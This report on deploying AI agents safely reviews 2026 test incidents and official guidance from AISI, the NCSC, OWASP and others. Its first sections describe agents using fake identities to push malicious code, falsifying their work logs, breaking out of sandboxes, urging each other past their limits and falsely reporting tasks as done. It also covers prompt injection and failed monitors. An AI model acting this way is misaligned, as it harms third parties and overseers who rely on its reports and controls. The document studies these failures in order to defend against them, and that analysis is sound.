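The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked its agents to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they must not do online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

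In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

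The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing finer controls on internet access and monitors that watch tests as they run. It will also check more carefully that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

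### What the agents were trying to achieve

No one has found evidence that these agents set out to do harm. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

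Some of this behaviour resembles the power-seeking that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is better evidence that agents will acquire resources when resources help than the shutdown scenarios Lynch and colleagues designed, because no one had set up the situation to provoke it. However, the agents were collecting these resources to get a test result. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight in its own four cases.

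An agent without malicious aims can still be deceptive, as the fake identities show. At OpenAI, some agents learned to falsify the record of their work so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. METR found such entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all from small trials. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt notes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whatever the motive, a falsified record also misleads people who later rely on it.

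Agents also persuaded each other to exceed their limits. One considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because it reasoned that its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Others read the same board, judged that the activity was wrong and left. Agents running the same model on the same task could therefore behave quite differently, so it is hard to predict from a few test runs what a large number of them will do.

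Breadth of ability mattered because the agents kept meeting obstacles that had little to do with hacking. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an e-mail address, which seemed to require a phone number. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free e-mail provider that did not require one. The agent in AISI's test had to judge what might persuade a stranger to approve code. A program that only looks for software flaws would have stopped at the first of these obstacles. A list of the agents' permissions would not have revealed this risk, because nobody had thought to include opening an e-mail account.

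### From tests to ordinary deployments

A publicity stunt is not a plausible explanation of the events. Hugging Face found the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and GitHub confirmed that agents in AISI's test had broken its rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful models. Developers do benefit when people think their models are powerful, and this may have affected how they described the events.

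A better objection is that the cases are weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail. The three intrusions that Anthropic first reported involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Much of this difference probably comes from the set-up, since every agent in AISI's test had internet access and most of Anthropic's tests are supposed to have none. In both, agents were told to attack something and the usual filters against hacking were off, so a company can't use either rate to estimate how often its invoice agent will misbehave.

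The normal safeguards appear to make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The developers ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for, and METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover safeguards. Still, an agent is probably much safer than the ones in these tests if its filters are on and no one has asked it to hack anything.

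The problem also arises outside hacking exercises. At OpenAI, it began in May during ordinary training tasks. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files because it had no internet access. It kept trying for a long time and eventually attempted to break into the package store. Missing files are common in office work. An invoice agent that cannot find a purchase order should report this and stop, but a persistent one may look for a way into systems where the order might be. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Even so, the incidents prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to issue interim advice on agents on 20 August, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

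*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study published before the summer's incidents, comes closer to everyday conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with live agents that had e-mail accounts, a chat service and files, and could run commands. Some of their requests were harmless, and others were attempts to cause trouble. The researchers describe eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. None of this required exceptional hacking skill. Because the researchers were looking for failures and chose cases to illustrate them, the study does not provide a failure rate either.

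## What official and industry guidance asks for

Since late 2025, governments, industry bodies and AI developers have published advice on running agents safely. Nearly all of it is voluntary. The documents address different readers, recommend different levels of caution, and give conflicting advice on whether agents should be used for sensitive work at all.

### The joint guidance of six agencies

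The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), words a few passages differently but gives the same central advice.

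The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent's task meets neither condition, because the agent releases money and can read every supplier's bank details. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions first, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer than automating it.

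The document is cautious partly because of its intended readers. The NSA (2026) presented it on 30 April as a guide for critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) announced it a day later to government and industry more widely. The design recommendations are mainly for developers, while those on deployment and operation are for vendors and organisations that run agents. A company that buys an agent can therefore start with deployment and operation, and use the design recommendations to question its supplier. An appendix lists ordinary security measures that should be in place before an organisation deploys any agent.

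None of this guidance is binding. The agencies describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes. One class, privilege risks, comes from excessive access and stolen identities. In the agencies' procurement example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every step happened under the agent's identity.

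Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, if the organisation has not separated its agents properly, an attacker who takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behavioural risks come from what the agent does to reach its goal. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when evaluated, which makes good test results less reassuring.

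Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input, and an agent may choose a malicious tool because the tool's description is persuasive. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why something happened. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third carries it out, investigators of a wrong payment may have three partial logs and be unable to find the cause.

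These classes overlap. In the procurement example, excessive access, a compromised tool and misleading logs all contribute to the loss. Anthropic's test incidents, made public after the guidance was published, also fit more than one class. The unintended internet connection was a configuration failure, but the models also continued after finding signs of real companies, which was a behavioural failure. Because of this overlap, the classes are more useful as a checklist for reviewing a planned deployment than for counting incidents.

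### Advice issued after the summer's incidents

On 24 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was in the news, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to read the joint guidance and make sure they could monitor and halt agents. On 20 August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice is for people who design or run systems in organisations of any size, including public bodies, according to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

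The NCSC advises organisations to start with how much autonomy a system needs, Mascellino reports, then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and choose controls to match. For higher-risk deployments, it recommends a robust sandbox and a network that refuses connections by default. It also calls for named people to be responsible for the agent's operation, and for a way to halt the agent at once, if necessary by cutting it off from the model that drives it.

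The NCSC counts logged-in sessions and keys as part of an agent's potential blast radius. This is helpful because many companies would leave them out when listing what an agent can access. If an invoice agent runs on a computer where an administrator is still logged in to the payroll system, it may be able to reach payroll even though nobody connected it to that system.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) described harnesses as the layer around one or more models that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents, a broader definition than just the software that runs the agent loop. Guidance specifically on harnesses followed in September, and *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* presents it as an explanation of how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. An iTnews headline, *ASD says prompt injection in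 AI cannot be fixed*, gives the reason for this emphasis. If prompt injection can't be prevented, the harness is the place to limit its effects.

The most recent Australian document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, was published on 12 November. It covers tests of models' hacking abilities, especially tests where the agent has tools or credentials, or where the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It expressly excludes agents in everyday operation. The document would have been useful to Irregular and Frontier Security in the spring, but the joint guidance is a better starting point for a company running an invoice agent.

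### Singapore, OWASP and the developers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It asks them to assess and limit the risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. It gives more attention than most security guidance to the people who approve agents' actions. It treats their tendency to over-trust automation as a separate risk, because someone who has approved a hundred correct payments may stop reading the requests.

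The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. It is mainly for developers and security teams. The first risk on the list is attackers redirecting an agent's goals. Others include misuse of tools, abuse of identities, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and rogue agents. OWASP also adds a principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege from access to autonomy, so that an agent has no more freedom to act than its task requires, even within systems it is allowed to use.

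The joint guidance includes OWASP's agentic list among its further resources, but its discussion of threats describes existing frameworks, including OWASP's separate list for language models, as focused on model weaknesses. The agentic list is the better choice for a company that wants a list of threats specific to agents.

The developers' main joint contribution is the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It divides responsibility among several parties. Developers assess the likely uses of their models and work on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the agent's stored notes. Deployers apply established security controls and check inputs and outputs. Companies that supply tools and harnesses form a separate group. The division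 is sensible, since a deployer can't retrain the model and a developer can't see the deployer's payment system. It also suits the developers, because it leaves much of the work of containing an agent to their customers.

Individual developers also publish rules. Anthropic's August 2025 framework for safe and trustworthy agents puts human control first. Claude Code, for instance, can read files by default but asks before changing code or systems, and users can give it standing permission for routine tasks. The constitution Anthropic published for its models in January 2026 tells them to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than orders, and not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down.

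A deployer can't enforce such rules but benefits when a model follows them. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, and the Australian testing guidance gives a similar warning about prompts and built-in safeguards. The summer's incidents support these warnings, since several models continued after identifying evidence that their targets were real.

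### What binding rules add

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public or the economy as a whole. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

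The Code gives official standing to a concern for which Uuk and colleagues found only "weakly plausible" evidence. That is defensible, because regulators often require companies to investigate a severe risk before anyone has shown it is likely. But the Code applies to the model's developer, so it gives the company running the invoice agent no duties or instructions.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do apply to deployers. The rules cover listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Deployers will have to monitor how a high-risk system works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

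Matching invoices is not on the list, but the Act classifies systems by use, so a general-purpose agent can become high-risk when someone gives it a new task. For example, the personnel department might use the invoice agent to rank job applicants, and recruitment is on the list. The company may then also take on the heavier duties of a provider, because it has changed the system's purpose. A company with a general-purpose agent therefore needs to track what its staff ask the agent to do as well as what it bought the agent for.

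All Australian government agencies and organisations that process government data must follow the Information Security Manual. Others must comply only if a law or an official direction requires it, according to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*. The manual's December 2025 edition added AI requirements for fine-grained permissions, resource limits and output filtering, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. In March 2026 the manual made boards or executive committees responsible for ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. Some of the otherwise voluntary advice could therefore be compulsory for a private company that handles government data.

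### The documents compared

The table compares the main recommendations relevant to agents. A dash means that a recommendation is not prominent in the document, not that the publisher rejects it.

| Document | Limited access | Separate identity | Isolation | Human approval | Logging | Shutdown | Dealings with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of six agencies, including the NSA and CISA | Minimum for the task | Yes, with the agent's own keys | Separate zones for high-risk agents | Before high-impact actions | All operations | Live interruption, then rollback | Trusted registry and mutual authentication |
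| NCSC interim advice | Only what the task requires | Yes | Sandbox for higher-risk agents | Oversight of higher-risk activity | Yes, as part of security operations | Immediate, including network access | – |
| Australian guidance on testing | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | – | Contained test environment | Human oversight | Monitoring | Tested in advance | – |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools and data | Yes | Restricted environments | At significant checkpoints | Yes | Ability to take agents offline | Tests of agents working together |
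| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Least privilege and least agency | Yes | For code that agents run | For high-impact actions | Yes | For rogue agents | Secure messages between agents |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Least privilege | – | Sandbox | – | Where appropriate | – | – |
| Anthropic's framework for agents | Read-only start in Claude Code | – | – | Before changes to code or systems | – | User can interrupt | – |

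Every publisher asks for limits on the agent's access, and most also ask for isolation, logs and a way to stop the agent. Their agreement carries some weight because they have different interests. It carries less weight than seven independent judgements would, because the NCSC helped write the joint guidance and the security bodies draw on one another's work.

Guidance on human approval varies more than the table might suggest. The six agencies want a person to approve a high-impact action before it happens, and they want the designer or operator, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. In its interim advice, the NCSC asks for real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. The invoice agent's payment would wait for approval under the six agencies' guidance, whereas under the NCSC's advice it could go through unless someone intervened in time.

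Interactions with other agents get the least attention. The joint guidance has the most detailed rules on these, such as refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, but a registry works best when one organisation controls who is on it. A framework by Reid and colleagues covers agents that belong to different organisations. The Australian government commissioned the framework but did not commit to following it.

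### Whether broad agents may do sensitive work

The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with much of their document. They recommend fresh credentials for every privileged action, and for high-stakes actions they want several agents to agree and a person to approve. Organisations would not need these controls if they all kept their agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies also note at the start of the document that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defence.

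The limit is most likely a starting point. The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and to extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when. They also advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But they give no test for whether these have matured, so an organisation that wants to move faster can decide for itself that they have.

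In a post accompanying the joint guidance, the NCSC said that an agent is not ready for deployment if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Greenberg in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. The August advice explains how to protect higher-risk deployments, which implies that some organisations will have them. Under Singapore's framework, which also sets no general ban, organisations should weigh factors such as how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change things and whether its actions can be reversed.

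A manager can apply a flat limit without judging whether a sandbox is strong enough, and the limit is harder to argue away under pressure to cut costs. Taken literally, though, it excludes much ordinary office work, since almost any company mailbox contains personal or confidential information. Organisations must also still decide what counts as low-risk. An agent that reads a whole mailbox to arrange a meeting has sensitive access, even though the task sounds harmless.

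The stricter rule is still the better default for a broad agent, provided that the company applies it to everything the agent can reach as well as to the task. Weighing each use separately works well for a narrow tool, but badly when one deceived model can carry information or authority from one use into another. A company that departs from the rule should be able to name the control that would stop the invoice agent from paying a fraudster even if the agent fails to detect the fraud.

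### What the recommendations rest on

The recommendations rest mostly on expert judgement and long experience with other computer systems. The joint guidance illustrates its five classes of risk with invented scenarios and does not measure how much any control reduces the number of incidents. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the NCSC based its interim advice on its own research, which had been under way for some time before the summer.

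The six agencies acknowledge that evaluations of agents only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. They say this can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They also consider the available security tools and standards immature. A company can therefore follow every recommendation and still not know how likely its agent is to fail.

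Much of the advice is long-established security practice, such as least privilege, short-lived credentials, separated networks and tested incident response plans. The agencies argue that organisations should manage agents within their existing security frameworks. This is reasonable for controls that work regardless of what the model does. A firewall that blocks a connection will block it whether the agent has made a mistake, obeyed a malicious e-mail or reasoned its way into an attack. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents got out through gaps in such controls. This doesn't discredit the controls in principle, but it shows that a barrier with one gap may not hold a persistent agent. The NCSC now warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them.

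Prompt injection lacks the kind of fix that exists for similar attacks on ordinary software. In SQL injection, a classic attack on databases, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, and an NCSC official argued in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* that there is a good chance no equivalent fix will ever exist.

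The official, named only as David C, regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a version of the confused deputy problem that can't be fully cured. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the conclusion that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. David C also expects that neither detecting injected prompts nor training models to put instructions above data will cure the problem. The joint guidance, which the NCSC helped to write a few months later, still recommends filters for prompt injection and a clear ranking of instructions. The two positions are compatible if a company uses filters to stop some attacks and designs the rest of the system assuming that others will get through.

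Several other ordinary security practices work only partly for agents. Investigators usually try to reproduce a fault, but an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again. Monitoring software flags departures from normal activity, but an attacker working through a trusted agent can look normal. Logs grow so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

For some of these problems, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. An analyst starts with a loss to avoid, such as paying a criminal, and lists the actions that control the process. The analyst then asks when each action would be dangerous, for example if the agent releases a payment before anyone has confirmed a supplier's new bank details, and how the whole system, including its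 staff, could let that happen. The method suits agents because it doesn't require predicting the model's output, but it depends on the analyst thinking of the right losses and situations.

ICAEW concludes from AISI's report on one of the summer's incidents that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. But AISI had given those agents open internet access, so the incident shows only that vigilance can help when barriers are missing. It doesn't justify preferring vigilance to a network that blocks connections by default.

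The newest recommendations have the weakest support. The joint guidance proposes that a second agent check each new task against policy, that redundant agents validate one another's outputs, and that agents earn trust scores. None of these measures has a track record comparable to least privilege. They may also fail in the same way as the agent they are meant to check, as Anthropic's new monitors did in the Mythos 5 case.

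## Deciding whether to deploy, and with how much autonomy

A company usually has to decide whether to deploy an agent without knowing how often it will fail. It can still work through the decision in order. It first asks whether the task needs an agent, then rates how bad the worst credible outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it. Next, it chooses a level of autonomy, tests the agent at that level, and records who accepts the remaining risk. The order matters because an early answer can settle whether to deploy. If the worst outcome is intolerable and no limit on the agent would prevent it, good test results don't justify deploying it.

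### Whether the task needs an agent

Many tasks need only a small part of what an agent can do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. The table lists the paper's five levels, with an invoice-processing example for each.

| What the model controls | Term | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
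| Nothing about how the program runs | Simple processor | Summarises an invoice for a clerk |
| Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Router | Sorts e-mails into invoices, reminders and complaints |
| Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Tool call | Picks the database query most likely to find the order |
| What to do next and when to stop | Multi-step agent | Investigates an invoice that covers parts of two orders |
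| New code, which it writes and runs | Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs a program to reconstruct a missing order |

Only the last two levels have the loop that makes a system an agent. A company should choose the lowest level that does the job, because each step up gives the model a decision that a programmer or a clerk used to make. Suppose 90% of invoices name a single order and match it exactly. A model can extract the figures from those invoices and an ordinary program can match them to the orders, so only the other 10% need an agent.

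The company should also count the time its staff will spend checking the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues note that people have to find and fix the errors agents introduce, even though sellers often promote agents as a way to get more done.

### How bad the worst outcome would be

The worst credible outcome is the most harm that the agent's access would allow if someone hijacked it or it made a serious mistake. For the invoice agent, this depends on the balance of the bank account and the bank's limits on transfers. If the account holds $2 million and the bank sets no transfer limit, $2 million is at risk, even if the average invoice is $800.

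It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A filter can catch a harmful sentence from a chatbot, but it can't take back an e-mail or a payment that an agent has already sent (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). A clerk can delete a drafted payment, and the bank may be able to recover a released one if the recipient hasn't moved the money. But nobody can recover suppliers' bank details once a stranger has them, so even read-only access can lead to permanent harm.

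The *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates harm to society along similar lines. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting any process it has started. Repairing the damage isn't part of persistence, so a company has to consider that separately. The playbook distinguishes three degrees of loss of control:

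- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

To see where published scenarios fall, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They convert the cost into a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

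score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US government used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data counted as national events. The 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so none of them counts as a deviation.

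The theft of $2 million from the invoice agent's account would score about 43, which makes it a deviation, although it could bankrupt a small company. The playbook is for policymakers, so a company needs its own thresholds, such as the largest loss it could absorb without missing payroll. The company should also rate severity and persistence separately. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so their graph can't show an event that costs little but is hard to stop, such as a slow leak of personal data. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure.

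Grading the harm is more useful than asking whether it counts as loss of control, because official definitions disagree. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice covers cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues argue that this could already include a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude the database incident.

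### Acting on what a deployer can change

Researchers don't yet understand well how a model's capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) contribute to loss of control. The playbook therefore concentrates on factors outside the model, namely its deployment context, affordances and permissions. A deployer can inspect and change these without knowing what the model would do if it had the chance.

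The deployment context is the agent's use and the environment it operates in. Stix and colleagues recommend first deciding whether that context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military work or AI research, and then working out how a failure might spread to connected systems. Next, they recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance and considering every action that affordance would make possible. The company might find that the invoice agent doesn't need web access because it can find suppliers' details in the database. Permissions then restrict the remaining affordances to the minimum the task needs. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future, highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions.

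Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into more critical work with broader access. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so limits on access would still be necessary even if researchers solved alignment. They think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the probability of any scenario.

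A stronger model may find uses for a tool that a weaker one would miss, as OpenAI's agents did with their package store. A company that switches to a stronger model should therefore review its list of affordances again, even if it hasn't added any tools.

### Five levels of autonomy

Once the company knows what could go wrong, it can decide how closely a person should be involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role.

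| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Calls on the agent when needed and approves anything it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Resolves problems the agent can't and signs off consequential actions |
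| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The framework illustrates the levels with one example, an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the agent tells the user when it can't get past a paywall. At level 3, the agent does most of the research but asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it asks only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

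The framework treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because the same model, with the same tools and computer, can be given more or less autonomy. It also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which an agent's tools can expand or limit. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Both affect the risk, and a company can reduce either one.

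The claim holds only to the extent that something outside the model enforces the choice. If a level 4 agent has to recognise for itself which actions are consequential, its real autonomy depends on its judgement. The framework lists this as an open question, along with how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting an approver who has stopped paying attention. A harness that blocks every payment until someone approves it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in this way. The company should also specify that the approver is a person, because the framework allows the "user" to be another AI agent.

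The invoice agent needs different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Drafting a payment suits level 4. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order and prepares the payment, contacting a clerk only when it gets stuck. A bad draft wastes a few minutes of the clerk's time. Level 5 would save little more time and would leave the agent with nobody to ask about a missing order.

Releasing a payment should start at level 1. The clerk decides whether to pay and makes the payment in the bank's own system, while the agent fetches the invoice and the order on request. Under the framework, level 1 is well suited to high-stakes expert work for which someone must be accountable. At level 4, a person would still approve each payment but would mostly be agreeing with the agent, which can lead to approving payments without checking them. If the agent's drafts prove reliable, the company could later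 use level 4 for routine payments to known accounts.

To make level 1 more than an instruction, the company has to take away the agent's credential for the payment system.

### Autonomy certificates

A company that buys an agent may want proof of the agent's autonomy level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body, such as AISI or METR, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of prompts and tools in a particular environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed, because such a change could affect how the agent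 deals with its user.

Certificates could correct a weakness in AI companies' safety policies, which often focus on whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. For example, an agent that can earn money by itself and one that only needs a person to click "approve" pose similar risks, but this focus may make the first seem much riskier.

The proposal suggests determining an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and then adding advice, until the agent reaches the threshold, and the minimum help it needed determines its level.

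This tells a company how much staff time an agent will need, but it partly brings back the confusion between autonomy and capability that the framework set out to remove. A poor agent that never asks for help would fail the early rounds and get a low autonomy level, even though it would act without consulting anyone once deployed. An evaluator would also have to record what the agent does when nobody helps it.

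Certificates would suit stable products better than general-purpose agents, which keep gaining new tools and tasks. They would also certify how an agent involves its user, not how safe it is. A level 2 agent with a bank credential can do harm that a level 5 calculator can't. A company can still adopt the renewal rule without waiting for a certifying body, by treating its own approval of an agent as void whenever the model, the tools or the task changes.

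### Whether fully autonomous agents should exist

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, the highest level on the scale. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. The four authors wrote their paper at Hugging Face the year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

Researchers collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, identified the values at stake, and asked how greater autonomy would affect each one. Accuracy is at risk because language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct, and the consequences can grow with autonomy. In a system that makes a single tool call, such an error may lead to the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, it can cause further errors, and in a fully autonomous agent there is no limit on what it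 can lead to. For some other values, autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. An agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, but it may also replace workers or encourage people to rely on it too much.

Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety because safety failures can cost lives and can also lead to breaches of privacy and security. Misplaced trust increases these risks. If people trust a hijacked agent, it may leak confidential information, which the attacker can use to harm the user's reputation or finances and to find new victims. A system with complete freedom to write and run code could also override human control. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people take on more risk as they give up more control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

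Even if risk rises with each level of autonomy, it doesn't follow that the highest level is the one to forbid. Justifying that ban would require showing that the last step adds more risk than benefit, but the paper compares values without measuring either risk or benefit.

Supporters of graded autonomy can reply that developers can avoid the worst risks without giving up capable agents, because a capable model is useful at every level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues would largely agree, since they accept semi-autonomous systems. The remaining dispute is about level 5, the top level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggests exceptions for work so complex that user involvement would demonstrably worsen the result, and for closed environments, such as sandboxes, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside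 world.

The summer's incidents weaken the second exception, since they involved environments that OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed were closed. They also make Mitchell and colleagues' definition less clear, because a coding agent in a sandbox stops operating within predefined constraints if it finds a way out. Mitchell and colleagues' position is narrower than that of Aguirre, who argues for Tool AI and would also restrict how general and intelligent an autonomous system could be.

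For a company deploying an agent, Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is sound wherever the agent's actions affect other people or can't be undone. The last step to full autonomy usually saves a few approvals but removes the chance to refuse an action. The invoice agent should also lose its tool for running code, since matching invoices doesn't require it. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents is harder to justify from this evidence, because researchers may need to study them to learn how to contain them.

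### How far tests can support the decision

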